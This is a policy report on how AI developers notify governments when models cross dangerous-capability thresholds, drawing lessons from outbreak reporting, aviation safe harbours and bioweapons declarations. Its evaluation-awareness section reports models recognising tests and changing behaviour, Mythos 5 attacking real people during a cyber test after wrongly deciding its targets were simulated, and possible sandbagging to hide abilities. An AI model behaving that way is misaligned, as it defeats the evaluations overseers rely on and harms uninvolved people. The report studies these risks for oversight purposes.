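Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes forecasts of future models' scores, an analysis of what might slow progress, and METR's reasons for thinking AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration. METR could share its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

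That concern is reasonable, and helping competitors move faster would also be bad for safety. But the concern applies mainly to publication. A confidential threshold notice could include the evidence METR had to leave out, provided the government office could keep it secret. This is one of the better arguments for telling governments directly instead of relying on published reports.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model,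 while the filing is about the company's research as a whole. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so anyone relying on the company's public documents had to find the news in the prospectus.

Anthropic had good reason to rely on expectations. It had warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is over. A notice based on a forecast therefore gives a government more time, but it is much harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. A government receiving such a notice should ask for the forecast itself and later compare it with what happened.

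Such judgements are likely to get harder. Ten days after the filing, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Developers judge a model by what it does in tests, so a model that recognises a test and behaves differently can mislead them. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic has looked for signs of this inside its models, using tools that partly reveal what a model is representing as it works. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's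 automated behaviour audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that influenced a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post argues that Anthropic has not estimated how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Recognising a test can make a model look more dangerous as well as less, because a model that believes nothing is at stake may show everything it can do. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently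 attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could have come from better training or from the models realising they were being evaluated. Two expert teams with access to the models could not settle the question from the models' behaviour alone. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening.

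Most of this evidence is about whether models behave well, whereas threshold judgements are usually about what they can do. A model that recognises a test hides a capability only if it also performs below its best, and none of these findings shows that a model has done so to stay under a biological threshold. But developers have to allow for the possibility. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that test awareness might be more common than the company believed.

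Suppose that, in the earlier example, a quarter of the dangerous models that the tests would have caught hide their ability instead. The tests now catch 60% of dangerous models instead of 80%, but they still wrongly flag 10% of the rest, so the government gets as many false alarms as before. The number of dangerous models missed doubles to 0.8 a year. Among models that the company judges to be below the threshold, the share that are dangerous rises from 2.4% to 4.7%.

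Developers can reduce the risk that tests miss an ability by making the tests more realistic, training the model to perform as well as it can on the task, and checking the model's internals for signs of test awareness. A notice or a Model Report should state which of these the developer did. Without that information, an official can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the tests failed to bring it out.

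### Abilities that appear after release

A threshold judgement applies to a model with the tools it had when it was tested. After release, users find better instructions for it, companies connect it to new software, and anyone who can download it can train it further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can increase the threat even when the model stays the same.

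Some thresholds depend directly on such tools. In the version of OpenAI's policy that the Frontier Model Forum compared in May 2025, a model could reach the "Critical" level if someone could connect it to equipment and have it complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A model might be able to plan all the steps but have no way of operating a laboratory. If another company later starts selling software that connects it to laboratory robots, the model may then be over the threshold, although nobody has retrained it and its developer may not have heard of the new product.

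A developer can allow for later improvements in tools by testing with the best ones available and leaving a safety margin. For example, if better tools tend to add ten points to a test score in the year after a release, a company whose threshold is 70 should act at 60. This lowers the cut-off, so it also produces more false alarms. Developers should also repeat the tests at intervals, since nobody can predict every tool. If people can download the model, finding out late that it has crossed the threshold is much less useful, because the developer cannot recall the copies. For such a model, the margin should be wider and the developer should send any notice before release.

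### Should governments set the scale?

At present each company writes its own thresholds, and the same word can mean different things. In May 2025 a model that significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known biological weapon would have reached Microsoft's "Critical" level. At OpenAI, helping a novice to create a known threat was only "High", and "Critical" required the model to help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or to complete the whole process without human help. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, while Anthropic's required only significant help to people with a basic scientific education who had money and up to a year. An official who received notices from all four companies would have to read all four policies before ranking the models by danger.

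A government could replace companies' own thresholds with a single scale. The lowest level might describe a model that gives no more help than a textbook, and the highest level a model that lets a single untrained person cause a pandemic. Notices from different companies would then be comparable, and officials could plan a response to each level in advance. Companies also could not change a threshold when a new model approached it, which is a risk when they set their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lead all of them to lower their standards together. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

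The best argument for letting companies set thresholds is that they know more and can act faster. Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026, and its August risk report lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Some of these changes may have been improvements that would have taken a government years. Companies also wrote thresholds for AI-accelerated research before any legislature did. An official scale could become outdated, as any fixed list of pathogens does, and developers might train their models to do well or badly on a published test. Keeping the details secret, as the US government does with its cyber threshold, prevents developers from training to the test but leaves them unsure exactly where the threshold is.

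On balance, a government scale would be better for notices, as long as companies could still set additional thresholds. The levels should describe what people could do with a model's help and change rarely. Specialists inside and outside the companies could revise the tests every few months and keep some questions secret. A scale would not make the tests more accurate, so officials would still receive false alarms and miss some dangerous models.

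Biology is the obvious place to begin agreeing on a scale, because the companies' definitions already have much in common. A scale for AI-accelerated research would be much harder to agree on. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had Anthropic's internal data and still could not say with confidence whether progress had doubled.

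## Why do those who should report hold back?

Companies, laboratories and governments often hold back because they would lose more by reporting honestly than by staying silent. For a frontier developer, delaying a release costs far more than the largest fine for a single violation of California's law, so the fine alone gives the developer little reason to report. Most of the evidence on how such incentives work comes from disease outbreaks, which countries must report to the World Health Organization (WHO).

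### When does reporting pay?

A simple model treats the decision as a comparison. A party reports if

C < (p × P) + B

where C is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that someone finds out if the party stays silent, P is the penalty it then suffers, and B is any benefit of candour. For an AI developer, C could include a delayed release, new restrictions, leaked secrets and ground lost to rivals.

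Suppose a developer expects a threshold notice to delay a release by 30 days, at a cost of $5 million a day, or $150 million in total. If the only penalty for staying silent is a fine of at most $1 million, as in California, silence is cheaper even if the developer is certain to be caught. For reporting to be cheaper, the fine would have to exceed $150 million, or $1.5 billion if the chance of being caught were one in ten.

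Even if only one notice in 20 caused a delay, the expected cost would be $7.5 million, still well above the fine.

The fine is only part of what a company could lose. If a hidden danger came to light, customers might leave, victims might sue, and officials might stop believing the company's other reports. If these losses came to $2 billion, reporting would make financial sense whenever the chance of discovery was above about 7.5%. A large company with government contracts has much more to lose than a start-up that will go bankrupt unless it releases its model soon.

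It is hard to raise the chance that a company will be caught if it fails to report crossing a capability threshold. A disease outbreak is usually discovered eventually because people fall ill and travel, but a dangerous AI capability may stay hidden until someone misuses it. A company that thinks misuse is unlikely will therefore expect to get away with not reporting.

A company can also avoid having to report dangerous capabilities by not testing for them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A developer that never ran a test has no results to conceal, so a penalty for concealment would not apply to it. The law therefore needs to require testing as well as reporting.

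### What countries must tell the WHO

Countries have tried to manage these incentives since a conference on cholera in 1851. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes two principles that grew out of that conference: states notify one another of disease, and they limit health measures that harm trade. The second principle reduces the trade that states lose by reporting, so that they will follow the first.

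The current rules are the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005. When something unusual happens, national officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

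If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. It must report a few diseases, including smallpox, without applying this test. Under the fourth question, a government that fears a travel ban has to count that fear as a reason to report.

Officials have 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to notify WHO, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. A country that lacks the information to answer the four questions should consult WHO anyway.

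Two other features of the Regulations reduce the incentive to stay silent. WHO can act on press reports and other outside information and ask a government to verify it within 24 hours, so an unreported event is more likely to be discovered. WHO also keeps most notices from other countries until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread, so an early report that turns out to be a false alarm does less harm to the country that made it. But the Regulations set no fine or other penalty for a country that fails to report.

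### Late reports and punished honesty

The 2005 revision followed the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. Cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the government did not report them to WHO until February 2003, and it hid the scale of the outbreak in Beijing until April. The rules at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report a new disease.

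By the time COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China did have such a duty. WHO's office in China learned of the cases on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website. WHO asked the government for information the next day and received it on 3 January. That day, Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) states that local reporting delays set back the global response by several weeks.

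Countries have sometimes suffered for reporting quickly. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's report, which showed that the variant had already reached Europe when the restrictions were placed on the country that found it first.

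Something similar happened to Uganda in 2026, when Ebola spread there from the Democratic Republic of Congo. By 13 June Uganda had 19 confirmed cases, nearly all of them Congolese nationals, compared with more than 676 in Congo. BSS's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) reports that the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates nevertheless barred travellers from both countries. A senior Ugandan health official replied that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly". allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that some restrictions were still in place in October, after Uganda had gone long enough without Ebola to be declared free of it. The government's chief whip, a former health minister, attributed this partly to continuing transmission across the border.

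Health officials had advised against such bans. PAHO (2026), WHO's regional office for the Americas, wrote that they have no basis in science and push travellers towards unmonitored border crossings. But *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that other countries cannot credibly promise to follow this advice. A government may sincerely support open reporting and still close its border when an outbreak frightens its voters. Uganda, for example, had closed its border with Congo by 28 May (The Express Tribune, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026), about two weeks before it complained about other countries' restrictions.

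An AI developer faces the same difficulty with a government. Officials may sincerely promise a measured response to a threshold notice, but they cannot know how they will react to a frightening one.

### Do countries respond to incentives?

The best evidence that those who should report hold back comes from meningitis in Africa. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases to WHO each year between 1980 and 2002. Two events during that period changed the consequences of reporting.

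The first was an outbreak in 1987 linked to the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia responded by requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, at a cost of about $55 each, and reportedly enforced the rule mainly on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A country that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. The second was a large outbreak in 1996, after which an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

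After the Saudi rule made trouble for countries that reported cases, the share of countries reporting them fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once reporting could bring a country vaccine, the share rose by about six points a year relative to the same trend. Reporting of measles, which neither change affected, showed no similar break.

Reporting fell much less in the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks, than outside it. The countries that stopped reporting were the ones that could hide an outbreak. A country with a few cases a year could plausibly report none, but nobody would have believed a country in the belt that suddenly claimed to have no cases.

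Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study cannot prove cause and effect. The fall after the Saudi rule is less certain than the later rise, because it was only weakly significant once they compared meningitis with measles. WHO introduced standard meningitis reporting at about the same time as the vaccine scheme, which could explain some of the rise. But better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

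*Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how quickly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found that unwillingness to report contributed to delays, in addition to any lack of ability.

However, many delays have a more innocent cause. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, 20 days passed between the first known patient's symptoms and the first positive laboratory result (Akem and Oben, 2026, *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*). Congo confirmed the type of virus and declared the outbreak the next day, so nearly all of the delay came before officials knew what they had. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, which examined outbreaks in WHO's African region in 2024, found that officials notified national authorities of most outbreaks on time and that the more serious delays were in responding.

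Comparing official reports with unofficial ones does not easily show how much of a delay is due to reluctance. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that from 2003 to mid-2009, WHO's reports of these outbreaks appeared an average of four days after those on ProMED-mail, an informal email service. Some of that delay may reflect reluctance, but WHO also has to confirm a report before publishing it, and an email service can move faster.

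### Who inside an organisation stops the report?

In the model, a country or company is a single decision-maker, but a report usually passes through several people, and any of them can stop it. Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories, mostly in Asia and the Pacific, and interviewed 16 of them. Half of those surveyed said that staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, 43% said the same of fear of punishment or blame, and 39% said it of pressure not to report.

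One interviewee described an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, that a hospital reported to its province. The interviewee thought the province had blocked the report from going further because the outbreak would have made trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. Another interviewee had investigated cholera in a tourist town that did not want to declare an outbreak. Some officials preferred to deal with an outbreak before reporting it. One official described sending WHO a letter after a week or two, well after the 24-hour deadline.

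Only 20% of those surveyed thought that punishing people who fail to report would have a high impact, compared with 45% for rewarding those who do and 71% for training. The respondents were the people who might be punished, which weakens the survey as evidence against punishment. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers. Still, the survey suggests that a large fine on an organisation may not influence the person who decides whether to pass on bad news.

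Surveys of accidents suggest that people also hold back for a more mundane reason: reporting is inconvenient. In a 2007 survey of 699 American surgeons in training, about half of those who had been stuck by a needle had not reported their most recent injury, most commonly for lack of time. In an international survey of about 2,400 scientists, published in Nature in 2013, about a quarter of junior researchers had had a laboratory injury that they did not tell their supervisor about. Many of these injuries were probably minor, but people who receive reports of only half of them will be slow to notice a pattern.

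At an AI company, researchers who run evaluations are the most likely to see a worrying result, but executives several levels above them decide whether to tell a government. A company can shorten this path by authorising its head of evaluations to send a preliminary notice without waiting for a launch decision. EcoHealth's long-overdue report on its coronavirus research shows how much time an organisation can lose when nobody treats reporting as urgent.

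### What changed in September 2025?

Amendments to the International Health Regulations came into force on 19 September 2025, but they did little about the reasons countries hold back from reporting. They created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority to coordinate its compliance, and set up a committee of member countries to discuss how well the rules are working. The committee is meant to help countries comply and has no power to punish them. Countries also rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency.

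Countries can still impose travel restrictions beyond what WHO recommends. Proposals to limit this freedom mostly failed, and the surviving amendment gives WHO's director-general a role in helping the countries involved settle their differences. South Africa would therefore have had little more protection from such restrictions in 2026 than in 2021.

The amendments do try to improve access to vaccines and other health products during an emergency, which could raise the benefit of reporting, as the meningitis scheme did. But that scheme gave vaccine only to countries that reported, whereas the new provisions apply once WHO has declared an emergency, whether or not a country reported promptly. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, though most said they first needed their parliaments' approval.

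### Declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what happens when countries face almost no consequences for failing to report. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987, its members have exchanged annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures. Countries are supposed to declare their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories, and any past work on biological weapons.

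Only a little over half of members have submitted a declaration in recent years, and that is an improvement. Most of the rest probably have nothing sinister to hide. The forms take work, and countries gain little from completing them and face no penalty for ignoring them.

A country with something to hide can leave it out of its declaration. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the start while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax from a military facility killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, it had blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted in its 1992 declaration that the offensive programme had existed.

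The declarations still had some value. They gave other governments something specific to compare with what defectors told them, and a false declaration is stronger evidence of bad faith than silence. But they gave no warning of the programme that mattered most. Threshold notices could fail in the same way if no government can check them, so a government would be unwise to rely on reassuring ones, however many it receives.

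### What is known about AI developers?

There is much less evidence about AI developers, and no public count of threshold notices to compare with what companies knew. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives, but not until 2027. New York's incident reporting begins in 2027.

Developers seem to reveal more when they can do so in confidence. The clearest evidence comes from the dispute over AI-accelerated research, which showed that Anthropic was more candid in its private risk report than in its public one and later redacted much of METR's most informative evidence. This evidence covers only one company and one topic.

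The consequences of leaving something out may also matter. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and companies that mislead investors can face expensive lawsuits. It might have been less direct if it had faced only California's fine. This is a guess, since Anthropic had other reasons to be open and had already discussed the subject in public.

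Other explanations for silence are conjecture. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might hold back for fear of exposing commercial secrets, damaging their reputation, incurring legal liability, or reporting when competitors do not. These reasons are all plausible, but they are predictions from 2024, not findings about what companies have done. The US government's use of export controls on AI models in June 2026 might also make developers more cautious about what they tell officials, though there is no direct evidence that it has.

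Reputation could even encourage companies to disclose. A company that announces a model powerful enough to need special protections is also advertising the model's capability. This may be one reason companies have sometimes volunteered such news at launch, when it helps sell the product, but it gives them no reason to tell a government months earlier.

### What a safe harbour can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that the authorities will not use a report against whoever makes it, or will use it only in part. The best-known example comes from American aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their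 company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report, and send alerts when they see an immediate hazard. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

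A pilot who files a report within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional breach of the rules, though the FAA can still record the breach. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Some of this would transfer well to AI. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours from legal liability and suggest that developers and outside experts could receive reports with the company's name removed. If one company's model escaped its test environment, for example, other developers could learn of it before their own models did the same. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, so readers would often guess which company had sent the report. Kolt and colleagues accept that anonymity may be difficult to achieve and think governments with good security should see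 the names.

A safe harbour helps only when people hold back because they fear the penalties it removes. Pilots mainly feared the FAA, which could promise not to punish them. In the earlier example, the developer was deterred by a 30-day delay costing $150 million, which immunity from fines and lawsuits would not reduce. A law could help more by limiting the delay. If officials had five days to decide whether a notice needed further action, the cost would fall to $25 million, and reporting would pay if the chance of discovery was above about 1.3% instead of 7.5%. If the company had to send the notice at least 30 days before its planned release, officials could review it while the company finished its own tests, and the review might cause no delay.

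A government cannot promise never to delay a model, because one purpose of a notice is to let it step in when the danger is real. But it can promise to decide quickly, keep the notice confidential, and treat competitors the same way. Equal treatment matters because much of the cost of a delay is business lost to rivals.

Governments could also offer something in return, as the meningitis scheme did. A developer that sends a notice might get help from security agencies in protecting its model weights, or early access to other companies' warnings. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Losing a large enough deposit would be a more serious penalty than a $1 million fine, but someone would still have to discover that the developer had failed to report.

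Bommasani and colleagues recommend a different kind of safe harbour, for outsiders who test AI models and may worry that a company will cut off their access or sue them. Protecting these testers would not change what the developer stands to lose by reporting, but it would make it more likely that someone else finds the danger first, which gives the developer more reason to report.

### Would immunity protect the negligent?

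Critics of safe harbours object that a careless company could confess and escape the consequences. This is a serious problem if the protection covers everything a report mentions, because a developer could release a model it knew to be dangerous, send a notice the same day, and later claim immunity in court.

The aviation rules show how to avoid most of this. They protect reporting and waive penalties for accidental breaches, but not for deliberate ones. An AI law could likewise exempt a company from penalties for crossing a threshold or making an honest mistake in its tests, but leave it liable for what it did next. Crossing a threshold is not in itself an offence under current laws, so a safe harbour for threshold notices would need to excuse less than one for accidents.

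Lawsuits are harder to deal with. A notice proves that the company knew about the danger on a particular date, which a victim's lawyer would want to show and the company would most like to keep out of court. If the law made notices inadmissible, companies would report more freely, but a notice would lose much of its value as a record of what they knew. A reasonable compromise is to make the notice inadmissible but still allow the underlying test results and emails as evidence, so that a company can't keep an awkward fact out of court by reporting it.

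### Would easy reporting flood the receiver?

If reporting is easy and those who report are protected, officials may receive more notices than they can read. The four-question test for outbreaks shows how this could happen. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) applied the test to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

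The test flagged 44 of the 46 events that mattered, but also 80 of the 129 that did not, so nearly two-thirds of the notices would have been false alarms. The investigator who applied the test disagreed with the experts most often about whether an event was serious or unusual. The word "significantly" in AI companies' thresholds leaves room for the same kind of disagreement.

Edelstein and colleagues thought this acceptable as long as the number of notices stayed low, since missing a dangerous outbreak is far worse than reading about a harmless one. The number did stay low, at least for the United States. By December 2011, more than four years after the rules took effect, WHO had posted 24 events that the country had reported, including an oil spill, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

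Threshold notices would be rarer still. In the earlier example of 20 frontier models a year, even the lowest cut-off produced only about seven notices, which a small office could examine closely. Reports of near misses are more likely to overwhelm it, because a developer might see thousands of attempts to get round its safeguards in a week. Developers could summarise these attempts monthly and send an immediate notice only when a model reaches a threshold or a serious incident occurs.

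Immunity could make the problem worse if companies sent vague notices about every model to protect themselves. A law can discourage this by protecting only the specific facts that a company discloses. A company would then get almost no protection for saying that a model "may have some dual-use capabilities", but a good deal for reporting the test, the score and its estimate of the danger.

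## Who receives the notice, and can they understand and share it?

A company with worrying findings about a model can report them to an office that has a legal right to certain reports but little ability to check them, or to one that has skilled testers but sees only what companies choose to show it. The European Union's AI Office comes closest to having both legal access and testing skill. The office that receives a report usually can't fix the problem alone. It has to warn people who can, and secrecy often makes that harder.

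### The offices and what they can do

| Receiver | What reaches it | People and money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The state's cybersecurity centre runs the reporting portal | None under SB 53 |
| New York's new office | Similar reports, from January 2027 | Part of the state's regulator of banks and insurers | None under the RAISE Act |
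| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that companies lend for testing | Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | Voluntary |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Questions about whether a model is a covered frontier model | Secret | Voluntary, for up to 30 days under the federal framework |
| Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse | Reports of software flaws | Shared between several departments | It handles flaws, not models |
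| EU AI Office | Computation notices, Model Reports and incident reports | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | It can require access for an evaluation |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models that companies lend for testing | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary |

California's notices go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially. The centre normally helps public bodies in the state defend their computers, so its staff should understand a report that someone has stolen a model's weights, but they are less likely to know whether a laboratory protocol written by a model would work.

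New York has put its office in the Department of Financial Services. Banks and insurers already have to report cyber incidents to that department within 72 hours, so its officials have experience with urgent reports from reluctant companies, though they have much less experience with AI.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has specialists who test models, but Britain's institute has had far more money. Its £66 million is, at 2025 exchange rates, more than eight times the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, state officials who had relied on those assessments would have to rely more on what companies publish.

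The NSA probably has the deepest cyber expertise of the seven, and its staff already have clearances. But it collects foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so it sometimes has a reason to keep a flaw secret. The US government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies argue over whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. There is no public equivalent for deciding who should hear about a dangerous AI capability.

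Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026, pools reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. It brings together the White House, the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), along with software organisations and infrastructure companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, and that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how sensitive data would be protected. In August the Treasury and CISA launched a tool for Gold Eagle that helps validate reports and identifies duplicates, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered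 vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government was overpromising, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The EU AI Office has the most complete information, because it receives Model Reports. Its roughly 125 staff in 2025 also had to write guidance, enforce the rest of the AI Act and promote European AI, so only some of them could work on frontier models. But with 5 to 15 companies to supervise, even a few dozen specialists could follow each one fairly closely.

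### A plan for passing warnings on

A government could receive a clear, honest notice and still not know which department should act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system to address this problem, loosely based on how the software industry handles security flaws.

The system has three roles. "Finders" discover that a model can do something dangerous. They might be company staff, government testers, contractors or independent researchers. They report what they find to a "coordinator", a government office that sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

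Defenders would belong to working groups, one for each type of danger, each with a lead agency. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, might lead on nuclear weapons. A working group would check whether the reported threat was real, plan a response and carry it out. If hundreds or thousands of people might die, the matter would go to the president and the National Security Council.

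The response would depend on the danger. A developer could restrict access to its model, a company that rents out computing power could tighten security or keep better records, and a government could protect whatever the model is good at attacking. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, a company finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and the company use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

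*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version of the proposal, estimates that a coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. If each person worked 220 days a year, the office would have about 33 working days of staff time per report at the low end and about three at the high end. Three days is enough to read a report and choose where to send it, but not to repeat a company's biology tests, which is why the plan leaves verification to the working groups.

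They expected most early reports to come from 5 to 10 companies, which means each company would send 10 to 200 reports a year. Those numbers make sense only if companies report evaluation results routinely, not just when a model crosses a threshold. A coordinator that receives routine results will find a later threshold notice easier to interpret, but it will also have many more dull documents to read.

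Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. At the time, the bureau was already receiving reports from AI developers under President Biden's executive order. They also considered three alternatives:

- CAISI's predecessor knew about AI safety, and companies might worry less about confiding in it because its parent agency is not a regulator.
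- CISA already shared cyber threat information with companies and other agencies, and could hold some of its meetings in private.
- An Energy Department office had links to nuclear specialists and classified test facilities, but was much smaller.

The export control bureau looks like a worse recipient now than it did in 2024. In June 2026 the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. A developer might hesitate to send an early, uncertain warning to the bureau that administers those controls. American aviation solved a similar problem by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect pilots' reports. By the same logic, CAISI would be a better recipient for first reports, although it belongs to the same department as the bureau, so companies may not find the separation very reassuring.

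### Which parts exist?

Developers, CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and private specialists all test frontier models, but the duty to report the results to the US government ended when President Trump revoked the order that created it. The rest of the reporting system had not been built by then. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues criticised the arrangement because the bureau that received the reports had neither the staff nor the instructions to pass them on.

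Gold Eagle resembles the proposed coordinator in cybersecurity, but it begins at a later stage, receiving reports of specific software flaws, some of them found by AI models. Under the federal framework, a warning that a new model can find thousands of such flaws goes to the NSA. The two could work well together if developers used the new model to search important software and sent the flaws to Gold Eagle before releasing it. Anthropic was expected to participate and had promised federal officials advance access to threat intelligence.

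Biology has no public equivalent of either. The health department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the FBI would all have some claim to lead the response to a model that could help someone make a pathogen. An official at CAISI who learned of such a model would probably know whom to call, but personal contacts are a poor substitute for a named office with a plan, particularly since people in AI policy change jobs often.

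The terms used in reports are also less settled than the proposal requires, and companies still use the same words for different levels of danger. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said, independently of one another, that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or to report too little because they fear that legal protections won't cover a borderline report.

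### How should California sort its reports?

California is the first American state that has to triage AI incident reports. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, names triage as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also warns that California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Triage depends on that information because an official with only a date and a "short and plain statement" of what happened can't do much to rank the incident.

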